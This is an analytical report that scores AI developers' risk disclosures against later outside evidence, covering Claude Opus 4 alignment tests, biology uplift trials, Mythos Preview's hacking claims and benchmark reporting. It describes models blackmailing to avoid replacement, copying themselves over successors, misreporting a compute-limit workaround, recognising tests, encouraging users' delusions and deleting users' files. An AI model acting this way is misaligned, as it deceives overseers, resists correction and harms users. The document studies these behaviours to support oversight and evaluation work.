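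Anthropic attributed this behaviour to the snapshot following harmful instructions far too readily. The company reduced this fault with several rounds of further training, and restored a dataset it had accidentally left out. It had no results from Apollo's tests for the final model, but believed that the model's behaviour in such scenarios was "now roughly in line with other deployed models".

### Outside tests of the released model

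Anthropic followed the card with a study of "agentic misalignment" in June 2025. Anthropic built the scenarios and ran them on its own models as well as other companies', so the study is not outside evidence. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) summarises some of its results. Besides blackmail, the scenarios gave models a chance to leak confidential documents or to deny emergency medical care to a dying adversary. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 behaved about as badly overall as Anthropic's Sonnet models. In a modified version, OpenAI's o3 used blackmail in 9% of runs and its o4-mini in 1%.

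Apollo Research published the first outside evidence on 19 June, in *More capable models are better at in-context scheming*. In one run, the released Opus 4 checked that a copy of itself had replaced its intended successor, then wrote a policy recommendation for the "new" model to find.

OpenAI's evidence came from a joint exercise in which the two companies tested each other's public models with some safeguards relaxed. OpenAI (2025) published its half on 27 August. It ran 13 simulated environments 100 times each, looking for misaligned actions and for lies about them afterwards. For example, a supervisor gives the model access to a restricted tool only if it promises not to use it, and the tool then turns out to be very useful. Sonnet 4 and o3 had the lowest rates of scheming overall. Opus 4 did worse with reasoning on than off, and OpenAI described o4-mini's results as similarly weak.

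The general claim that Opus 4 will deceive people and resist replacement in extreme test scenarios therefore counts as accurately disclosed, with a discovery lag of zero. Two outside organisations found this behaviour in the released model, and nothing they described was more severe than what Anthropic had published. Their results are not fully independent, because Apollo helped OpenAI design its test environments.

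Scoring the 84% figure requires an outside run of the same scenario, because neither Apollo nor OpenAI reported a blackmail rate for Opus 4. The claim would count as overstated if outsiders found a rate below 28%. It could never count as underweighted under the ratio test, because even blackmail in every run would give a ratio of only 1.2.

OpenAI's tests cast doubt on a third claim, Anthropic's statement that Opus 4's extreme actions were "consistently legible" because the model nearly always described them openly. In one of OpenAI's environments, the model's fixed quota of computing units was too small for its task, but a loophole let it get round the limit. When challenged about this, Opus 4 planned an explanation that would avoid admitting what it had changed. OpenAI found Opus 4's reasoning harder to interpret than o3's, because Opus 4 often avoided words associated with lying even when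 it was deceiving someone.

In an October 2025 risk report, Anthropic (2025) added that its training had probably discouraged Opus 4 from revealing harmful information in its written reasoning. Staff had misunderstood one another about this, which became clear only when METR asked questions while reviewing the report. Readers now have less reason to rely on the claim about legibility than they had in May, but it still cannot be scored, because it concerned acts such as blackmail and OpenAI tested milder deceptions.

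### Whether the repair worked

With Anthropic's permission, Apollo Research ran its seven tasks on the released model and compared the results with those from the early snapshot. In one version of the tasks, Apollo gave the model a goal and told it that nothing else mattered. Another version kept the goal but left out this "nudge", and one task also had a version with no goal.

| Instructions | Tasks with less scheming | Tasks with more scheming | Overall rate of scheming |
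|---|---|---|---|
| Goal with a strong nudge | 4 | 3 | No significant change |
| Goal without a nudge, or no goal | 5 | 1 | Roughly halved |

The repair helped, but even the halved rate was higher than that of any Sonnet model. The pattern also fits poorly with Anthropic's explanation. If the snapshot's main fault was obeying its instructions too readily, the repair should have helped most where the instructions were most forceful, but Apollo found no significant change there. This does not refute the explanation, because Anthropic had worked on openly harmful instructions, and an order to pursue renewable energy above all else is not openly harmful.

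Anthropic's claim that the final model was "roughly in line with other deployed models" is not scorable, because Anthropic did not name the models or define "roughly". Apollo's results count against the claim if Anthropic meant its own Sonnet models. If Anthropic meant the whole industry, OpenAI's results give the claim some support, because Opus 4 did about as badly as o4-mini, which was then in ChatGPT, and OpenAI found almost no difference on average between the two companies' models. A claim that Opus 4 schemed no more than twice as often as Claude Sonnet 3.7 on Apollo's tasks would have been scorable.

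Anthropic's own evidence for the claim was also weak. It came partly from an automated auditor, a Claude-based agent that invents scenarios and tries them on the model. After using this tool in the joint exercise, Bowman and colleagues wrote that it often struggled to carry out scenarios about deception and self-preservation, so they withheld the numbers. Anthropic later disclosed that it had also used the auditor's tools to make a few dozen training prompts for Opus 4, which it considered too few to distort the audit. That is plausible because the auditor varies its scenarios.

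#### The missing second audit

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* called it "a strange choice" to hire Apollo, receive such a warning and then not hire it again to test the final model. This is a good objection, because a repair can miss part of a fault or introduce a new one, and Apollo's tasks were the obvious way to check. Apollo did rerun them, but it published the results 28 days after release. The same commenter thought companies that neither admit such risks nor reduce them were far worse.

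The objection does not justify the code "underweighted: decision". Anthropic retrained the model before releasing it, so it had not ignored the warning. According to the card, Anthropic's rulebook requires tests before a release for weapons of mass destruction, cybersecurity and autonomous capabilities, but not for scheming.

Anthropic could at least have added Apollo's results to the card when it amended the document in July and September 2025, but the change log lists only footnotes, formatting and corrected figures for a coding test.

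### The dispute over artificial scenarios

Critics argue that these tests cannot show what a model tends to do when nobody has arranged the situation to provoke it. In the blackmail test, Anthropic supplied the threat, the secret and an instruction to think about long-term goals, and it removed every ethical way to avoid the threat. A model that blackmails someone under those conditions may just be continuing an obvious story.

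The testers largely accept this. Anthropic pointed out that Apollo used company names such as "SocialMedia Co." and that most of its prompts told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost". Apollo Research conceded that its scenarios were simple, and that a higher score could reflect greater ability or greater willingness to scheme. It considered only the version that gave the model no goal a clean measure of propensity. OpenAI also warned that its stress tests don't reflect typical use.

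Models may also realise they are being tested. Apollo found that they said so in their reasoning, and acted on it, in less than 1% of cases. Anthropic saw clear signs of such awareness in about 5% of its automated audit conversations with Opus 4, and saw little change in behaviour when it appeared. Neither figure includes cases where a model recognises a test without writing it down.

Readers had little information to judge the blackmail test for themselves. Commenting on a post by Zach Stein-Perlman, one reader complained that the card devoted only a few lines to the test. Stein-Perlman replied that it wasn't obvious what further details would help, and that Anthropic presumably had not expected so much attention.

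Anthropic says in its defence that the tests were never meant to measure how often such things happen. Bowman and colleagues call their scenarios "existence proofs" that every model they tested will do these things for certain prompts. This defence is sound, because a single blackmail attempt shows that training did not rule blackmail out. But it also means that the 84% figure is no basis for predicting real incidents or for ranking models by how misaligned they are.

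Apollo's comparison answers the critics better, because Apollo varied the pressure on the model. The early snapshot still schemed on almost all the tasks when Apollo removed the nudge, so the nudge cannot have been the whole cause. Further tests of this kind, with more realistic settings and more options for the model, could show how much of the behaviour depends on how the test is set up.

Anthropic also wrote that the extreme actions "do not appear to reflect a tendency" found in ordinary contexts. In October it defended this claim with evidence from staff reports, user complaints and automatic monitoring of most internal use of its coding tool, none of which had called the card's findings into question. After the release, Apollo rewrote its advice on the early snapshot to say that everyday users would be "likely to experience forms of deception" from that version, though it also wondered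 whether its original recommendation had been too cautious. The claim about ordinary use cannot be scored, because outsiders have no representative sample of what Opus 4 did for its customers.

### A reassurance that did not hold up

Anthropic's alarming findings proved more reliable than one of its reassuring findings, which concerned sycophancy. In the same assessment, Anthropic reported "no serious sycophancy" and wrote that Opus 4 would not generally endorse users' false claims.

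In August, Bowman and colleagues described simulated conversations in which models encouraged users with apparent symptoms of psychosis or mania. Every model they tested did this at times, but it was especially common in Opus 4 and GPT-4.1. The models typically questioned the delusion and suggested getting help at first, then began encouraging the user after being ignored for a few turns. Anthropic later called the severity of this behaviour its most concerning new finding about Opus 4 since the system card. It explained that the reassuring early results had mostly reflected the model's replies near the start of conversations.

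This case is "underweighted: size" because encouraging someone's delusions can cause lasting harm, and Anthropic had told readers the problem was not serious. The discovery lag from release to the August report is 97 days. The case is counted separately, with developers' own discoveries. Anthropic changed the model's standing instructions in response and reported moderate progress on sycophancy in Opus 4.1.

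### Later Claude models

Good results from newer models are harder to interpret, since a model may behave well in a blackmail scenario only because it recognises the test. Anthropic reported warning signs in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, which were more aware of being tested, and expected that near-future models might be able to subvert its alignment tests.

In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models acting as research assistants inside a simulated AI company would sabotage safety research. They also measured how well the models could distinguish tests from real use. The models included Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an unreleased Claude snapshot.

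Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company during the 2026 cyber tests while carrying out its assigned task. The attack is not evidence about blackmail, because the model was not trying to prevent its own replacement.

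## Warnings that may have been too strong: biology and cyber

Developers can also warn of dangers that later prove small. Two warnings are worth checking for this because outsiders later tested the abilities behind them. The first came in 2025, when Anthropic and OpenAI adopted stronger biological safeguards as a precaution. The second came in April 2026, when Anthropic held back its model Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability.

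### The biology ratings

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard, which it had never applied before. The standard adds automatic filters that block certain help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and more than 100 controls against theft of the model. Anthropic wrote that it had "not yet determined whether Claude Opus 4 capabilities actually require the protections", and explained in a longer report that it "could not rule out the need for the ASL-3 Standard".

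In July 2025 OpenAI rated ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and uses a computer for its user, as High in biology and chemistry. The system card said "we do not have definitive evidence" that the model could give novices real help towards severe biological harm, the ability that defines High. OpenAI repeated this caveat for GPT-5 in August. Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI employee who thought it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release ChatGPT agent without safeguards against such harm.

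Both companies applied the safeguards without proof that the models needed them. Anthropic's rulebook requires the stronger standard unless the company has established that a model is well below the threshold. Such a rule produces false alarms by design. If a company adds safeguards whenever it sees at least a 10% chance of serious danger, most of the models that get them may turn out not to have needed them.

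### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) describes the best outside test of these warnings. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use language models and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without guidance in a real laboratory on five tasks that simulate producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The models, which included Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3, had their safety classifiers turned off, so the trial measured what the models could do rather than how well the safeguards worked.

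The main outcome was whether participants completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with language models did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%). If one more person had succeeded in the first group and one fewer in the second, the language models would have appeared to help.

The completion rate with language models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the true rate without models is 6.6%, that interval covers about 1 to 13 completions among 77 people. Even if the models had doubled people's chances, a split of four completions with models to five without, or one less favorable to the models, would still occur about one time in seven. Hong and colleagues calculated that their trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They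 had planned for far higher completion rates, 40.4% with language models and 18.8% without. At the rate they observed, if models made no difference, a trial would need about 460 people per group for an 80% chance of ruling out a doubling.

Some other results favour the language models. In the cell culture task, 69% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, a difference just short of statistical significance. After the low completion rates became clear, the researchers also chose to pool all five tasks, and estimated that language models raise success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4. The interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, and its upper limit matches that of the main result only by coincidence. This estimate deserves less weight than a planned analysis, but it makes a modest benefit more plausible than none.

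The trial is better evidence against a large effect. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 27% of people with language models would complete the core tasks, about five times the actual share. Participants also rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model.

### Why the trial does not refute the hedge

"We cannot rule this out" is a claim about the evidence a company has. It would have been false if the companies' own results in 2025 had already ruled out the danger, and a trial published in 2026 can't show that they had.

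The trial should still make the danger seem less likely. Suppose a company had put a 30% chance on the models doubling novices' success and a 70% chance on no effect. Four completions against five should lower the 30% to about 15%. A company cannot dismiss a 15% chance when the possible harm is a deadly outbreak.

The threat also extends beyond novices using mid-2025 models. Someone with laboratory experience might notice a wrong answer that a novice would follow, and newer models may give fewer wrong answers. The participants had an equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials, which made their work easier than an attacker's. But they had only eight weeks, could not study the tasks outside their sessions and could not ask other people for help. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of "worst-case frontier risk".

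The models listed for the trial do not include ChatGPT agent. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent*, a review of OpenAI's safety evidence, found that the agent performed similarly to o3 on OpenAI's tests, so the trial has some indirect relevance to it. GPT-5 became available to participants only about two weeks before the trial ended.

Both warnings are therefore not scorable. A hedged warning should get a class only if it contains something outsiders can test, such as a 20% chance that the model at least doubles the share of novices who complete a named procedure. If these two counted as "accurately disclosed" because the companies said the evidence was inconclusive and it still is, any developer could earn credit by adding the same hedge to every risk.

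A hedge also becomes less useful if the company keeps repeating it. OpenAI was still rating models as High in biology as a precaution when it released GPT-5.6, a year after ChatGPT agent. Anthropic wrote that it would keep evaluating Opus 4 and might remove or adjust the safeguards if the model proved to be below the threshold. Companies that make such ratings should report what they have since done to find out whether the models reach the threshold.

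### Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview

The warning about Mythos Preview was much more definite. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (7 April 2026) claimed that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. According to Anthropic, Mythos Preview had already found high-severity vulnerabilities by the thousand, and no major operating system or web browser was free of them. Anthropic also warned that the consequences could be severe if such abilities spread. Instead of releasing the model generally, Anthropic gave access to 11 launch partners and more than 40 other organisations so that they could repair important software first.

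A vulnerability is a weakness in software, and an exploit is a working attack that uses one. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared Anthropic's models on both. Claude Opus 4.6 turned vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser into exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times when Anthropic repeated the experiment.

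Carlini and colleagues were more cautious than the announcement about the thousands of vulnerabilities, saying they could not be certain that all of them were of high or critical severity. Contractors had reviewed 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of them. But Anthropic sends the most severe bugs for review first, so the agreement rate may differ for the rest.

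Over 99% of the vulnerabilities were still unpatched, so Anthropic withheld the details. It published hashes for some of them. These are digital fingerprints that can later prove Anthropic had a particular document in April, but they can't prove that the vulnerability is serious. Anthropic promised to replace each hash with the document within 135 days of reporting the vulnerability to the software's maintainers. For anything reported by 7 April, the deadline was 20 August at the latest, so scorers can now check whether Anthropic kept its promise.

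### The case against the alarm

Critics argued that cheaper models could already do much of this. AISLE, which sells AI tools for finding vulnerabilities, gave small open models the relevant code for vulnerabilities that Anthropic had showcased. In AISLE's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, all eight models detected a vulnerability in FreeBSD, an operating system. AISLE accepted that Anthropic's results were real. Its own test skipped much of the search, however, because it had isolated the code for the models. AISLE partly addressed this in *System Over Model*, where its software found the same vulnerability without hand-picked code, using models as small as before. Detecting a known vulnerability is still much easier than building a working exploit.

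In *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, Newport relayed the objections that the Firefox attack worked only with common security features disabled and that it built on earlier discoveries by Opus. These are good reasons not to treat the 181 exploits as attacks that would work on ordinary users, but they do much less to weaken the comparison with Opus 4.6, which had attempted the same experiment.

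Mythos Preview was tested on real software in a scan of the data-transfer tool curl. Curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, reported in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that the scan found one vulnerability, of low severity, and produced four false positives. He saw no evidence that Mythos Preview found problems better than earlier tools had. But curl is one of the most heavily audited programs in the world, and other AI tools had already scanned it, so there may have been little left to find.

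### What AISI found

AISI tested Mythos Preview on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that it estimates would take a human 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later version of the same model completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. That version also completed a second simulation, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

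Three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate between 7% and 65%, and six successes are compatible with a rate between 26% and 88%. These two scores alone don't prove that the newer checkpoint was better, but the success on the second simulation is additional evidence that it was.

The difference between versions matters because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also completed "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts. Sceptics pointed out that GPT-5.5's release had caused no catastrophe, and many comparisons showed it to be about as good as Mythos Preview. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that some of these comparisons had used an early internal checkpoint of Mythos Preview. The version Anthropic gave its partners was much stronger, and AISI's May results were for that version.

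Epoch AI, a research organisation, combined about 15 tests that mostly measure exploit development. It estimated that the partners' version was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead.

Epoch AI was less sure that Mythos Preview was much better at finding vulnerabilities. In May, 21 major organisations recorded 262% more high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities than their 2025 baseline, but Anthropic had also promised up to $100 million in usage credits. Earlier models might have found many of the same vulnerabilities with that much spending. Epoch AI thought Mythos Preview's advantage was more in producing fewer false positives and judging severity better.

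| Anthropic's claim in April 2026 | Class |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview is a leap in building exploits | Accurately disclosed |
| Mythos Preview is a leap in finding vulnerabilities | Not scorable |
| It has found thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities | Pending |
| The consequences could be severe if such abilities spread | Not scorable |

The first score depends on tests by people outside Anthropic, although Epoch AI's index also includes some results from developers. AISI's simulations support it only for weakly defended networks, because they had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. A critic could reasonably choose "overstated" for the second claim, given the results from curl and AISLE. However, that class would require a controlled comparison of models searching the same unfamiliar code with the same budget, and neither source provides one.

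In May, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that the ability to build exploits and chain them into complete attacks had concerned Anthropic most. The best-supported claim was therefore also a main reason for restricting the model. Carlini and colleagues had already made the same contrast with Opus 4.6 on the day of the announcement, so this emphasis predated the criticism.

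### Motives for exaggerating

Stenberg thought the excitement about Mythos Preview was mostly marketing. A company that calls its model dangerously good at hacking also advertises that the model is good at programming. Caution can improve a company's reputation too. In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for rating ChatGPT agent as High "even without definitive evidence of risk".

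Defenders of Anthropic reply that few companies try to win business customers by telling them a product is dangerous. Anthropic also gave up sales by not releasing Mythos Preview to the general market, and it admits that its biological filters sometimes block legitimate questions. The critics have interests too, since AISLE would lose business if customers thought that only the most advanced models could find serious vulnerabilities.

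A company's motives should not affect how a gap is classified, because a company can profit from a true warning, but they are a reason to look for evidence from people with different interests. AISI and Epoch AI supplied such evidence for exploit development. The evidence for the number of vulnerabilities still comes mostly from Anthropic. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* reports more than 10,000 high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities in the first month, but it attributes that figure to the project.

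### Why overstatement is the hardest error to prove

If no disaster follows a warning, the warning may have been wrong, or people may have acted on it in time. Anthropic's partners used the months before wider access to repair their software, and both companies' biological filters block some of the requests the companies were worried about.

Suppose that releasing a model without precautions would bring a 10% chance of a major attack within a year, and that precautions reduce this to 2%. With precautions, a year without an attack is 98% likely if the warning was right and 100% likely if there was never any danger, so it is almost no evidence either way. Even without precautions, a year without an attack would be 90% likely if the warning was right.

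Claims about a model's abilities are easier to test than forecasts of harm, because a tester can switch off the safeguards and measure what the model does. If Mythos Preview had done no better than Opus 4.6 in AISI's simulations, Anthropic's claim of a leap in ability would have been in serious doubt, regardless of what its partners had repaired in the meantime.

Warnings about biology are harder to test because nobody can ethically ask novices to make a dangerous pathogen. Researchers have to use harmless substitutes, so a developer can always reply that the real threat involves other people, other organisms or a newer model. This will sometimes be true, as it partly is for the trial by Hong and colleagues. But relying on substitutes also means that a developer could exaggerate biological risks for years without anyone being able to prove it.

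## Claims that outsiders cannot check

Many claims in system cards can't be sorted into the four classes because outsiders lack the information to test them. OpenAI wrote that Sol's "absolute rates remain low" without giving a rate, and Anthropic did not name the "other deployed models" to which it compared Claude Opus 4. Tables of test results often omit details needed to repeat the tests, even though they look more precise.

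In an audit presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Chaudhury examined 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 AI developers. The audit used a six-field reproducibility rubric to judge whether a reader could validate each claim from only the information released with it. Only 21% of the claims, about 13, were directly verifiable. The others failed mainly because the wording was ambiguous, the developer had not fully described the test procedure, or outsiders had no access to the context of the evaluation.

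Chaudhury presents the audit as a proof of concept. It covers about four claims per document, far fewer than a long system card contains, so a different selection could give a different percentage. In a larger audit of 68 model cards from Hugging Face and 24 reports from HELM, a public benchmarking project, Mahule found 20.1% of all claims and 28.1% of safety claims to be unsubstantiated. Because of that sample, the larger audit is weaker evidence about the leading developers' long system cards.

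A claim that fails such an audit can still be classified later. Readers could not have reproduced the tests behind OpenAI's warning that Sol might delete important data, but the warning proved correct when Sol deleted users' home directories. A fully documented claim can also stay unclassified for years if nobody repeats the test.

### Missing details in biology tests

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) set a reporting standard in August 2025 for tests of whether a model could help someone make biological or chemical weapons. Its 28 criteria cover details such as the number of questions, the exact model version and the scores of human experts. A report earns one point for each criterion it satisfies and half a point for each it partly satisfies.

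*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three reports came out between April and June 2025, before the standard existed. Two of the researchers graded most of the tests independently, then all three researchers settled disagreements and asked the companies for comments.

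In Reed and colleagues' summary, at least one report partly satisfied 16 of the 23 criteria, but individual tests scored much lower. OpenAI at least partly satisfied 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. The best-documented tests from Anthropic and Google DeepMind reached 11 of 23 and 5 of 19. Reed and colleagues had chosen companies with unusually detailed reports, so the industry as a whole probably did worse.

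A missing detail can change what a score means. OpenAI reported that o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59% on a virology test in which the model picks a single answer. SecureBio, which created the test, recommends a harder version in which the model has to find all the correct answers, and there o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI had stated which format it used, but SecureBio published its recommendation only later, so readers of the report had little reason to suspect a difference that didn't show up in the easier format.

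Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores to the comparison, Gemini outscored the experts on three of the six tests and possibly matched them on the others. The virology comparison is biased in Gemini's favor because the experts had taken the harder version of the test.

No report satisfied the other seven criteria. The most serious omission is that no developer specified concretely which results would have changed its conclusion. If a developer concludes that a model lacks dangerous abilities but doesn't say what score would have shown otherwise, outsiders who get a higher score cannot prove the conclusion wrong. Reed and colleagues noted that OpenAI used "indicative thresholds" internally, and a year later OpenAI published them in the GPT-5.6 card. OpenAI's precautionary High rating for those models showed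 that the thresholds still don't determine the rating.

Developers sometimes have good reasons to withhold details. Test questions about weapons could help attackers, and published questions can end up in training data, so a model may just remember the answers. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers publish one example with the sensitive parts removed and give the full details to an independent party who can publicly vouch for the method. The claim may still be impossible to score, but readers would know that someone outside the company had examined it.

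### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card

*CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research institute Simula, reports that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results in Anthropic's June 2026 system card. Some depend on Anthropic's internal test software or proprietary methods, and others need very large computing budgets or settings that customers can't select. The card covers Claude Fable 5, which is for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, a configuration of the same model that has fewer safeguards and is only for vetted partners. Simula compared the card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google.

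Simula found similar practices at OpenAI and Google, and thought Anthropic gave more information than either company about competing models and contamination (test material leaking into the training data). However, Anthropic had stopped publishing some details about contamination.

Simula also wrote that Anthropic reported worsening results quietly, under a reassuring headline. One example was AISI's finding that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. The criticism is fair for that result, which is missing from the card's executive summary, but less fair for self-harm, another of Simula's examples, because Anthropic mentions "some regressions" on that subject in the same summary. All of these results still count as disclosed.

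Simula also found that Anthropic had added a background measure that lowered the model's performance on advanced tasks, and had not explicitly told users. An outsider who got a lower score than Anthropic could not tell whether the card was wrong or the measure had been active. Simula was probably referring to the first version of a safeguard against using Fable 5 to develop competing AI models. Anthropic had replaced that version by 11 June, according to the change log (Anthropic, 2026). In Anthropic's apps, the new version passes the request to an Opus model and tells the user which model answered.

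Simula reports that Anthropic had shut down both models for all users worldwide to comply with a US export-control order, so for a time nobody could have checked the card by using them.

### Two scores for one model

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions. It measures how efficiently a player works out the rules and wins, compared with humans. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), claims that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3" with a score of 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published the same day, gives two best scores, 99.9% and 62.7%.

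The scores differ because ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, used two harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to a task and controls what information the model retains. ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for all companies' models and carries forward only the notes each model writes. The other harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations to fit in the model's working memory.

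| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness with OpenAI's features |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better with OpenAI's features and no reasoning effort than with the standard harness and maximum effort, so the harness mattered more than the reasoning setting.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had explained the effect in July. On the standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol lost its private reasoning after every move, so it had to work out the game again each time. Once the record of play grew too long, it also lost access to its oldest moves. Fixing both problems raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI argues that tests should use the settings its customers use, which is reasonable for anyone deciding whether to buy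 the product. ARC Prize's standard harness is better for comparing companies because it gives every model the same conditions.

Astra's score of 99.9% is accurate for the conditions that OpenAI described in a footnote, and ARC Prize obtained it too. But OpenAI's results table put it next to a score of 7.8% for Sol, which came from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that the like-for-like figures are 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol. That is still an eightfold improvement, but OpenAI's table implies almost thirteenfold. OpenAI had good reason to know that the comparison was unfair, since it had shown five weeks earlier how much the standard harness lowered Sol's score.

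ARC Prize now plans to publish labelled results for both harnesses. If it had published only one set of results, an outsider who had the other set could have accused OpenAI of exaggerating or ARC Prize of testing badly, even though both had measured correctly.

TNW reports that Fortune compared saved copies of the same announcement and found that OpenAI had changed five figures after publication. Astra's score on an internal test for hallucinations, or invented facts, went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the model checkpoint, the harness and the run. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, looked for the method in the system card and found that OpenAI had not even given the number of test items.

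The number of test items determines how precisely the score estimates the true error rate. If the test had 120 items, OpenAI's 4.2% would mean five errors, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 9%. With 10,000 items, the range would be 3.8% to 4.6%. An outsider who measured 8% on the same test would contradict OpenAI's figure if the test had 10,000 items, but not if it had 120.

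### Weak tests and an outdated checkpoint

Developers have also published scores that were too low because they had not got their models to perform as well as they could. Researchers use the term elicitation for getting a model to do its best, which includes giving it suitable tools and prompts, fixing simple formatting errors and allowing several attempts. Poor elicitation is a safety problem when a developer uses a low score as evidence that a model is not dangerous.

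Anthropic reported scores of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 3.6 and 0.24 for Sonnet 3.7 on part of RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills. METR had already got 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6 on the same tasks. The difference between the two testers' scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the difference Anthropic reported between the two models. Other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better methods for drawing out the model's abilities, and raised the score on one set from 5% to 100%. The model was probably still not dangerous, but Meta's tests had not shown that.

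Google DeepMind corrected its own figure for a test of AI research. It first reported a score of about 0.15, based on one attempt at each task. When it recalculated the score to allow several attempts, the result was about 0.72. Extra attempts can raise a score a lot even if the model is no more capable. For example, a model that solves a problem in 15% of attempts has a 73% chance of solving it at least once in eight independent attempts. A single attempt may be the right measure for a customer who can't check the answers, but an attacker can usually try again.

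Outside testers can also fail to elicit a model's full ability. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic studies of AI, warns that researchers may describe their prompts fully and still use poor ones, so its figures leave out part of the problem. A low score from an outside tester is therefore weak evidence that a developer overstated an ability, unless the tester shows that the model had a fair chance to demonstrate it.

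Many of the tests in the system card for OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model released in December 2024, used an earlier training snapshot, or checkpoint, according to thezvi's blog post *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*. The post quotes an OpenAI employee, who posts as Roon, as saying that the company ran its tests for severe risks on a checkpoint that was worse at following instructions, and that he was not sure why it had not communicated this better. OpenAI did not substantively answer thezvi's questions about which results applied to the released model.

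Roon's defence was that these tests are meant to certify that a model is not dangerous, not to show off its abilities. But that makes the choice of checkpoint more important, because a weaker version can pass a safety test that the released model would fail. A scorer would have to classify claims based on the old checkpoint as not scorable for the released o1, since the versions don't match. thezvi presumed that METR's results in the same card came from the final model, but METR estimated that about 70% of the failures it saw were probably spurious, such as mistakes in using the tools. OpenAI had not told METR which tool formats the model was trained on.

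Some reporting has improved since then. In the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card, Anthropic says that all results come from the final snapshots unless it specifies otherwise, and that it notes which of the two configurations it tested. In the Astra announcement, OpenAI says which of the two versions of Sol its results apply to. A scorer can now often match versions without relying on employees' posts.

Researchers disagree about whether reporting has improved. Reed and colleagues had the impression that model reports had grown more detailed over time. Brundage and colleagues cite analyses that found a decline in quality, and note that cards often mention outside testers without explaining their methods. Both could be right, since a card can get longer and still omit the details needed to repeat a test. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) found that 96.5% of records in public databases of results lacked at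 least one basic detail needed for reproduction.

### How vague claims distort the scores

A developer can avoid bad scores by making claims that nobody can test. In the invented example below, two developers each make 100 claims, one writing precisely and the other vaguely.

| | Precise developer | Vague developer |
|---|---|---|
| Not scorable | 20 | 80 |
| Accurate | 68 | 18 |
| Inaccurate | 12 | 2 |
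| Inaccurate share of scored claims | 15% | 10% |
| Possible inaccurate share of all claims | 12% to 32% | 2% to 82% |

If the record showed only the scored claims, the vague developer would look better, but that comparison is unreliable because it leaves out the unscorable claims. The last row gives a range for each developer, from the result if every unscorable claim was accurate to the result if every one was inaccurate. The precise developer got at most 32 claims wrong, while the vague one could have got as many as 82 wrong.

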